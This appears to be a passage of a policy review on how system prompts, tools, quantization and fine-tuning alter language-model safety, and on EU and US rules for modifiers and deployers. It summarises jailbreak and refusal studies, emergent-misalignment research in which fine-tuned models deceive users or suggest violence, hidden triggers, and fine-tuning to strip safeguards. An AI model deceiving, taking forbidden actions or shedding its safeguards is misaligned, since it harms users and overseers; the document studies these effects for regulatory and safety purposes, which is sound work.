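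Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version's refusal rate on harmless requests written in a similar style was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so it had become more cautious without clearly getting better at spotting harm. Neither of the other two models changed significantly at 4 bits, and the 8-bit version of Llama behaved much like the original.

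Kadadekar and Kaya both applied GPTQ, a compression method, to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and got opposite results. Refusals fell by 21 points in Kadadekar's test, while compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5 points in Kaya's. They used different prompts, and Kaya used different compression software, so both may be right. A deployer therefore can't assume that a published result for "the 4-bit version" applies to the copy it has downloaded. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing any 4-bit version with its original.

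### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have found the same effect in newer ones.

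In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two such collections. Each contained 14,624 examples, with safety-related questions left out. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. They tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of these requests that the models fulfilled.

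In the repeated runs, two versions of the Llama model fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests after four passes through the same data, a difference of about 40 requests. A hospital that fine-tunes again every year on similar records therefore can't rely on last year's safety results.

The researchers also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and harmful responses increased much less than after training on the human-written answers. The training procedure was the same, so the new content or style of the human-written answers seems to have caused most of the larger increase. This is a problem for hospitals, which usually fine-tune a model to make it write differently.

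Studies of medical models are closer to what the hospital in Aarau did. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that had further medical training. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave biased judgements on 6 of 40 pairs of cases testing for demographic bias, and a medically trained version did so on 13. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 11% of the time.

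Medical training does not always make a model less safe, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from it, but results varied by model family. UltraMedical's versions were consistently safer than the originals, while those of Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Comparisons like this can't show which part of the training made the difference, because the teams used different data and methods. They do suggest that a hospital can add medical knowledge to a model without making it less safe if it designs the training for both.

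### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on bad examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. They called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

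A hospital would not train a model to do harm, but its records may contain bad advice, and a software firm's old code will certainly contain flaws. To find out how widespread the effect is, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the same subject as the training data. The score for each behaviour is the increase in its rate as a share of the largest increase possible:

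Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceives users in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4-31B, which had the second-lowest score at 0.079, are the newest of the eight models. This isn't enough to conclude that newer models are immune, because Gemma-4 scored 0.425 for deception alone and the training method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests.

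The study also has a reassuring result for deployers with clean data. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless counterpart, with the same questions but good answers, and training on these counterparts caused almost no misbehaviour. This seems to conflict with Fraser and colleagues' finding that harmless data made matters worse every time. Domingues and colleagues used mostly newer models and a single pass through the data, which may explain the difference. They trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

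The usual test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions and can miss a problem. Fine-tuning on one set of bad maths answers raised models' deception scores by an average of 0.31, yet the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. A hospital that relied on a short, general test after fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that the training had not made its model misaligned.

### Countermeasures

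A simple precaution is to mix good examples into the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) combined the flawed code with helpful, honest conversations in various proportions. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

Models gave misaligned answers much more often when the prompts resembled their training data. A model whose training data was only 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as computer code. Training the model afterwards on 10,000 good examples left the same kind of hidden problem. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned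 answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues still think mixing in good examples can be worthwhile, because it often removes the general misbehaviour and reduces the rest. Their experiments used deliberately bad data, so a hospital with ordinary records should face a smaller risk. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge notes should test the model's refusals with requests that look like discharge notes, as well as standard questions.

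Researchers are also developing more technical methods. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that is linked to broad misbehaviour. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to restore a fine-tuned model's safeguards while compressing it. This took under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card. Both methods are promising but need access to the model's internals and more expertise than most hospitals have. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, a deployer should also check that such a repair still works on requests resembling the fine-tuning data.

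### Whether bigger changes have bigger effects

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect when comparing different kinds of change, or the same change in different models. Rewording a system prompt, which alters none of the weights, changed how often one model took forbidden actions by 57 points. The same fine-tuning procedure had a large effect on Ministral and almost none on Qwen3.8. Kaya also altered Llama's weights at random by as much as 4-bit compression does, and on average these changes had almost no effect on compliance. Compression's effect on compliance came from its particular pattern of rounding errors.

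The size of a change matters more when comparing changes of the same kind. When Kaya scaled the rounding errors up and down, Llama's behaviour changed almost in proportion. In Kadadekar's study, most losses came with heavier compression. Dubiński and colleagues found that more flawed code generally led to more misaligned answers to questions in the code format, although the rate for some questions rose and then fell.

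This is a problem for any rule based on the size of a modification, such as the EU's threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning on 14,624 examples uses a tiny fraction of that, but it made the developer's refusal rates useless for the models that Fraser and colleagues tested. The CLIA criterion, which is whether a change could affect performance, fits the evidence better, but its drawback is that almost any change to a model would meet it.

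The table shows which of the developer's results each change puts in doubt. The entries on dangerous capabilities are based mostly on reasoning about what each change adds, except for retrieval, where the experiments measured the effect directly.

| Change | Developer's results in doubt | Effect in the experiments | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Mainly a change in readiness to refuse | Good for open models, thin for the newest closed ones |
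| Retrieved documents | Refusals; dangerous capabilities if the documents contain relevant knowledge | Large when the documents held the answer, otherwise small in most models | Moderate: well controlled, but only small open models |
| Stored memories | Refusals | Weaker safeguards in most categories of harm | Limited |
| Tools | Refusals measured in chat; dangerous capabilities | 11–54% of requests refused in chat led to unsafe actions | Moderate: consistent across models, but in artificial settings |
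| Scaffolds without outside tools | Bias, truthfulness and sycophancy; dangerous capabilities | Two had almost no average effect, and one lowered scores by 7.3 points | Good for averages, weak for any one model |
| Compression to 8 bits | Probably none | No reliable change | Moderate: small models only |
| Compression to 4 bits | Refusals | From 68 points fewer refusals to 10 points less compliance with jailbreaks | Good evidence that results vary, but only from small models |
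| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | Refusals and bias; dangerous capabilities if the data are relevant | Large in some small models, near zero in a newer study | Mixed |
| Fine-tuning on flawed data | Most results on behaviour, including deception | From almost nothing to more than half of the possible increase | Good for open models; two older closed models also affected |

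## When someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties

Fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples can make a developer's refusal rates useless as evidence, and somebody then has to produce new evidence. A law can give that job to the modifier or leave it with the developer, but it needs a threshold at which responsibility passes from one to the other. The American laboratory rule sets this threshold very low, while the EU's rule for general-purpose models sets it so high that hardly any modifier reaches it.

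Under CLIA, the US rules for clinical laboratories, a laboratory that changes a cleared test in a way that could affect its performance becomes responsible for the evidence of that performance, however little effort the change took.

The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the "provider" of the modified model and takes on a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the Commission's view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few modifiers could measure such a change, so the Commission offers a simpler indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic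 operations that training takes.

A modifier below that threshold has none of a model provider's duties. It may still have duties for the product it builds, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems.

### The arithmetic of one-third

For large language models that use all their weights on every piece of text, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to predict each token and about four more to work out how the weight should change.

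Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10⁸ = 4.2×10¹⁹ operations. If the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3×10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1×10²⁴. The hospital's fine-tuning uses about 1/50,000 of the threshold.

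The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so a modifier that trains the whole model reaches the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. In this example, the hospital would need more than five trillion tokens, or five billion notes.

The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a single fixed figure would treat the two differently. One of its examples is a model with only 1.7 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens. To reach a third of that, the hospital would need 12 trillion tokens, 120,000 times its 100 million.

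If a modifier does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of the 10²³ operations above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

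The table compares these thresholds with the hospital's fine-tuning. The times assume the speed and rate of use that the Commission applies to an Nvidia H100 processor in one of its examples. In practice, the hospital would split the work across several processors, because a model this large would not fit on one.

| Training | Operations | Multiple of the hospital's run | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
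| The hospital's fine-tuning | 4.2×10¹⁹ | 1 | 24 hours |
| A third of 10²³ | 3.3×10²² | 800 | 2 years |
| A third of the original training in the example | 2.1×10²⁴ | 50,000 | 135 years |
| A third of 10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁴ | 80,000 | 214 years |

Even Meditron-70B, an unusually ambitious medical adaptation of Llama 2 from 2023, fell short of the threshold. Its additional training used about 48 billion tokens of medical text and roughly 2×10²² operations. Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so reaching the threshold would have taken about 14 times as much additional data.

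The substitute figures can be much stricter than the main rule. If the hospital could not find out or estimate how its 70-billion-weight model was trained, and the model had no systemic risk, the threshold would fall from 2.1×10²⁴ to 3.3×10²², a factor of about 60. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask the developer for the real figure. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an unofficial guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents the substitute figures as the general rule, which could lead a company to think it had crossed a threshold when it was far below it.

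System prompts, document collections and tools use no training compute, so they could never reach the threshold, however much they changed the model's behaviour.

### What a modifier has to do above the threshold

A modifier that becomes a provider must prepare the same two sets of documentation as a developer, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission limits these duties to the modification and the data used for it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

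For most models, then, a modifier who crosses the threshold mainly takes on more paperwork. The documentation for the AI Office must include evaluation results, but unlike the laboratory rule for modified assays, the Act doesn't list the properties that the modifier has to measure.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks. The modifier must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties are closer to a laboratory's full study, though they concern harm to society at large rather than whether the model suits a particular hospital. The Commission can fine a provider up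 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers face a different rule when they change their own models. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses, so further training alone doesn't give the developer a new model's duties. The developer still has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

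It can be unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, because the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor. A hospital that uses a fine-tuning service might therefore not be the modifier in law, even if it chose every training example. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later answers from the AI Office that also link a modifier's duties to its operational control over the result.

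### The legal weight of the guidelines

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the European Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a modifier that stays well below the one-third threshold probably faces little risk of enforcement for now. A court could still decide that a smaller modification changed a model enough to make the modifier a provider.

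The threshold seems not to have changed in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no new rule for modifiers, and its summary of the guidelines fits the July 2025 text, although it gives them two different dates in 2026, which might suggest a new edition. The unofficial guide still gave the one-third figure in August 2026. The Commission has said it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

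Enforcement has begun with developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. CADE reports that the AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

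### The Commission's reasons for a high threshold

Under EU product law, only important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may turn it into a new product. The European Commission starts from this principle and expects a modification that uses a third of the original model's training compute to make such a change. A modification of that size would probably also involve a lot of new data, so it would make sense to ask the modifier for a copyright policy and a data summary.

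The European Commission also wants to avoid overburdening the vast majority of companies that build on existing models, and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, thousands of small companies would have to send documentation to an office that could not read most of it.

Compute is also easy to estimate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and almost no hospital would be close enough to the threshold for an error of that size to matter.

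The objection to using compute is that it is a poor measure of risk. The Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute is an even worse guide to whether a modified model still refuses dangerous requests, because small changes can greatly affect refusals.

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model with systemic risk to remove its safeguards could count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's general test. The modified model might help with requests that the original refused, which could be a significant change in systemic risk. But the person clearly would not count as a provider under the Commission's compute indicator. Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2.1×10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1.6 million times less than a third of 10²⁵. In its published answers, the Commission treats the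 indicator as the deciding test, so it seems unlikely to pursue such a case under these rules.

The Commission shifts duties to large modifiers partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should be able to foresee the effects of modifications below the threshold and cover them in its own risk assessment. That is optimistic, since the same fine-tuning procedure has had large effects on one model and almost none on another. The division of work is still coherent, with the developer answering for small changes and the modifier for very large ones, whereas CLIA makes the modifier answer for both.

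### Changing the purpose or design of an AI system

The Act has a second rule for when someone who modifies an AI system, meaning a finished product built on a model, takes on the developer's duties. This rule covers only "high-risk" systems. Some are products, such as certain medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. The others have uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

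Article 25 turns a deployer or other company into the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on compute. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' notes, and the supplier has ruled out high-risk uses. The emergency department then rewrites the prompt so that the tool ranks arriving patients by urgency. The hospital has not changed the model's weights, but it has given the tool a purpose listed in Annex III, so it would become the provider of a high-risk system. CMS treats off-label use of a laboratory test similarly.

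A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements, or alter the purpose the provider assessed. A supplier that has assessed its tool with several models could therefore let customers switch among them, but a customer that substitutes a model the supplier never considered might take on the provider's duties.

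Those duties include testing a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into use. The provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose. For the emergency department, this might mean deciding how often the tool may rank a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent, and then measuring how often it does. Such testing is much closer to a laboratory's full study than anything the Act requires of an ordinary modifier of a general-purpose model.

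*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 25 to help new providers do this work. The original provider must now cooperate closely with the new one. Where relevant, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. A hospital could use this information to decide what to test.

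But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers will have a strong incentive to include this exclusion. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses. One clear exclusion could therefore free the original provider from both the high-risk rules and the duty to help a customer that ignores it. The hospital that repurposed the summariser would then have a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

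The amended regulation also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including AI models. These agreements must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. The requirement seems hard to apply when a hospital downloads an open-weight model, because the hospital may have no contact with the developer.

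Some uses close to triage may fall outside the high-risk rules. According to Mayer Brown's summary of the draft guidance, a system that only refers a person to relevant data could be doing a "preparatory task" and qualify for an exemption, whereas one that makes a specific recommendation could not. A tool that found the relevant notes for a triage nurse might be exempt, but not if it proposed an urgency score. A small change to a prompt could bring a tool within the exemption or take it outside.

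### What ordinary deployers have to do, and when

A deployer that uses a high-risk system as supplied has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

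None of these duties requires the deployer to check the provider's performance figures before using the system on real people. A US laboratory must make such a check for an ordinary cleared glucose assay. The EU relies more on the provider's assessment and on monitoring after deployment, so a hospital might not learn that a system works badly on its own patients until staff are using it.

Before first using a system listed in Annex III, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office must provide a questionnaire for this, and deployers can refer to assessments already made under data protection law. A deployer can complete the assessment without measuring how accurate the system is.

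These duties do not apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

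Modifying an older system can also bring new duties. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to keep an old design when a safer one would bring them under the full rules. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the dates also move for public authorities that operate high-risk systems, which could matter to Europe's many public hospitals.

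### Modifiers and deployers in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. If a company fine-tunes a model that another developer trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, the result is therefore still a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning took only 4.2×10¹⁹ operations.

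A company that modifies a model does not necessarily become a "frontier developer", to whom the law's duties apply. The definition refers to the computing power that the person has used, or intends to use, to train the model, so the most natural reading is that a modifier must use more than 10²⁶ operations itself. The wording is not entirely clear, because the definition also refers to a total that includes the original training run. If a court counted the earlier developer's compute, anyone who fine-tuned a large enough open-weight model could become a frontier developer. The legislature probably did not intend that, and even then the heaviest duties would fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

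SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated fine-tuning as creating a new covered model if it took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Its compute threshold for modifiers was about nine times the EU's substitute figure for models with systemic risk, so it would have affected even fewer modifiers.

State rules that make deployers test or review AI tend to cover particular industries. In California, health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary must periodically review the tool's performance and revise it to improve accuracy. Colorado requires certain insurers to document how they test their algorithms and outside consumer data for unfair discrimination. Neither rule requires a hospital to check a general-purpose model before using it to summarise notes.

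Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was a broader attempt. As passed, it treated anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system as a developer. It also required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of such a modification. The assessment had to describe how the deployer evaluated the system's performance, but the Act did not prescribe a test. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026.

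The Colorado Act defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This definition is tied more directly to risk than a compute threshold is, and it could cover a change to a prompt. But it concerns only one kind of harm, and a company might need to test for discrimination to find out whether it had become a developer.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies an incentive to test the systems they deploy but does not generally require them to. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, may have a defence. This would benefit a careful hospital, but a hospital could still skip the tests and hope that nothing went wrong.

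### Whether to regulate modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to the risks of modified models. Policymakers could regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risk from modifications, or rely on other tools, such as clearer liability law and voluntary guidance.

The case for regulating modifiers is that they know what they are changing and can decide not to. CLIA regulates laboratories that modify assays, but a laboratory already has a certificate, a qualified director and regular inspections before it modifies one. Anyone with suitable hardware can modify an open-weight model, and no regulator has a list of the people who do. Williams and colleagues worry that rules for such a large and varied group would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work.

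There are far fewer frontier developers, and a regulator can find all of them. A developer that keeps its weights private can screen customers' training data, test each fine-tuned version, or stop offering fine-tuning. A developer has much less control over open weights, because it can't recall downloaded copies. It would have to consider likely modifications before release, and could withhold the weights if they looked too dangerous. A rule that held developers responsible for every possible modification could therefore push them towards closed models, which would leave a hospital like Aarau's with fewer models it can run on its own computers.

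Liability avoids the need to decide in advance which modifications matter. If a hospital's fine-tuned model leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge note and a patient is harmed, a court can examine what the hospital tested and what the developer told it. The prospect of liability could be a reasonable incentive to prevent ordinary errors. It is a much weaker incentive when a modified model could help someone make a weapon, because the damage could far exceed what the modifier can pay, and the victims might never trace the harm to a particular model. Voluntary guidance costs little and is easy to update, but it will mostly influence organisations already inclined to be careful.

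Williams and colleagues conclude that some regulation of developers will probably be necessary, and that regulation of modifiers may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The case for regulating developers seems right for dangerous capabilities, because developers have the expertise and the helpful-only models. It is less convincing for a hospital's own clinical task, because a developer can't measure how a fine-tuned model performs on records the developer has never seen. Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with severe risks from the model itself, so a hospital would need other rules for the accuracy of its notes.

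### Using the developer's safety case as the trigger

If policymakers regulate modifiers, they have to decide which ones to include. Williams and colleagues suggest asking whether the original developer's safety case still holds after the modification, as an alternative to using compute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A modifier could rely on the original argument unless its changes broke that argument, in which case it would need to supply new evidence.

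A good criterion should identify the modifications that raise risk, and modifiers should be able to apply it without great expense or uncertainty. The safety-case trigger is good at identifying those modifications. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it knows too little to give serious help with a biological weapon, even when it doesn't refuse. Fine-tuning on discharge notes probably wouldn't affect that argument. If the developer instead argues that the model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests, the same fine-tuning could invalidate the argument. A compute threshold would treat both cases alike, although only the second calls for new evidence.

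The trigger can also cover changes that use no compute. A developer might argue that its model is safe because separate software blocks dangerous requests. If a customer ran the model without that software, the argument would no longer hold, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

It does much worse on ease of use. A modifier can't tell whether an argument still holds without reading it, and a system card rarely sets one out in full. Developers may have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case about weapons secret. Even with the whole safety case, a hospital would often have to fine-tune the model and test it to find out whether it still refused harmful requests. The hospital would then have done much of the evaluation work before knowing whether the law required it.

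The developer's choice of argument would also decide who had to do the testing. A cautious or self-interested developer could write a narrow safety case that any modification would invalidate, and so pass the work to all its customers. A vague safety case would let modifiers claim that none of their changes mattered. An independent reviewer would need to check the limits the developer had set, much as the FDA reviews a manufacturer's claims for an assay.

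The table compares the main triggers by how well they follow risk and how easily a modifier could apply them.

| Trigger | Where it applies | How well it follows risk | Can the modifier apply it alone? | Who it would include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change that could affect performance | US laboratories | Misses little, but includes many harmless changes | Yes | Nearly every deployer, if applied to AI models |
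| More than a third of the original compute | General-purpose models in the EU | Somewhat for added capability, badly for lost safeguards | Yes, if it can estimate the original compute | Almost nobody at present |
| A new high-risk purpose, or a change outside the original assessment | High-risk AI systems in the EU, from December 2027 | Well for changes of purpose; otherwise depends on the assessment | Often for purpose, but otherwise it needs the supplier's documents | Companies whose systems are or become high-risk |
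| The original safety case no longer holds | Proposal only | Well, if the safety case is sound | Rarely, without the developer's help | Depends on what the developer's argument relies on |

Under the EU's definition, whether a modification is substantial depends on whether the original provider planned for it. A developer could make the safety-case trigger more practical in a similar way, by publishing a list of the modifications that its safety case covers. The list might include any system prompt that leaves the blocking software on, compression to 8 bits, and fine-tuning that keeps refusals above a stated rate on a sample test supplied by the developer. To include fine-tuning, the developer would have to test some modified versions itself and leave a margin for changes that others will probably make.

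With a list like this, the fine-tuning hospital could run the sample test on its new model and compare the result with the stated rate, without having to judge the whole argument. If the model passed, the hospital could keep relying on the developer's argument about dangerous requests and concentrate on testing its discharge notes. If the model failed, the hospital would have to repair it, produce its own evidence, or go back to the version the developer tested.

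## What a deployer should check in an unmodified model

A hospital that uses a model exactly as supplied, with the supplier's weights, prompt and safeguards, still has to check whether the supplier's figures hold for its own patients. The clearest evidence that they may not comes from an older, simpler kind of AI that predicts one outcome instead of writing text.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to infection, and patients do better if staff treat it early. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet listed its area under the curve (AUC) as 76–83%. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would get 50%. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan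 reported an AUC of 63% across nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, when Epic evaluated its sepsis prediction model, it identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was not the clinically useful one. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

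*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside studies of this first version ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 83–86%.

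| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of patients above that score who had sepsis | Share of all visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended, perhaps far fewer. A hospital that only compared its AUC with Epic's would have missed this problem, because that comparison gave little cause for concern at any of the four. A higher AUC also did not guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, largely because sepsis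 was rarer among its patients.

All four health systems had trained the model further on their own records before using it, so Wong and colleagues can't say how it performs as sold. The study is still a good argument for local checks, because the sites differed this much even after each had fitted the model to its own patients.

### Four checks for a general-purpose model

The laboratory's short check covers accuracy, precision, reportable range and normal values. Each has a rough counterpart when a deployer checks a model it uses as supplied.

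| Laboratory's check | Check on the model | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rerun a sample of the developer's public tests through the deployer's own connection | The wrong model, wrong settings or a missing safeguard |
| Precision | Run the same cases several times | Answers that change when the case has not |
| Reportable range | Try very long, very short and unusual inputs, and every language in use | Inputs that staff should handle themselves |
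| Normal values | Test on the deployer's own cases and users, and set cutoffs from the results | A poor fit with local patients, records or working habits |

**Accuracy.** The deployer should run this check through the connection its staff will use, because a cloud service or a software supplier may have changed a setting on the way. Only some of the developer's results are suitable, as most of the tests of refusals are private. For a test scored right or wrong, chance alone should keep the deployer's score within this margin of the published one about 95% of the time:

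margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the published score and n is the number of questions. If the developer reports 90%, the margin is about 6 points with 100 questions and 2.6 points with 500. If a faulty setting has lowered the model's true score to 85%, the deployer would notice about 40% of the time with 100 questions and more than 90% of the time with 500. An automatically scored test costs little to run, so there is no good reason to use only 100 questions.

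Some deployers can't run even this check. The San Diego summariser had one fixed prompt and one task, so the hospital could not have given it a list of exam questions. A hospital in that position has to ask its supplier to rerun the test, and should at least get the exact name and version of the model in writing.

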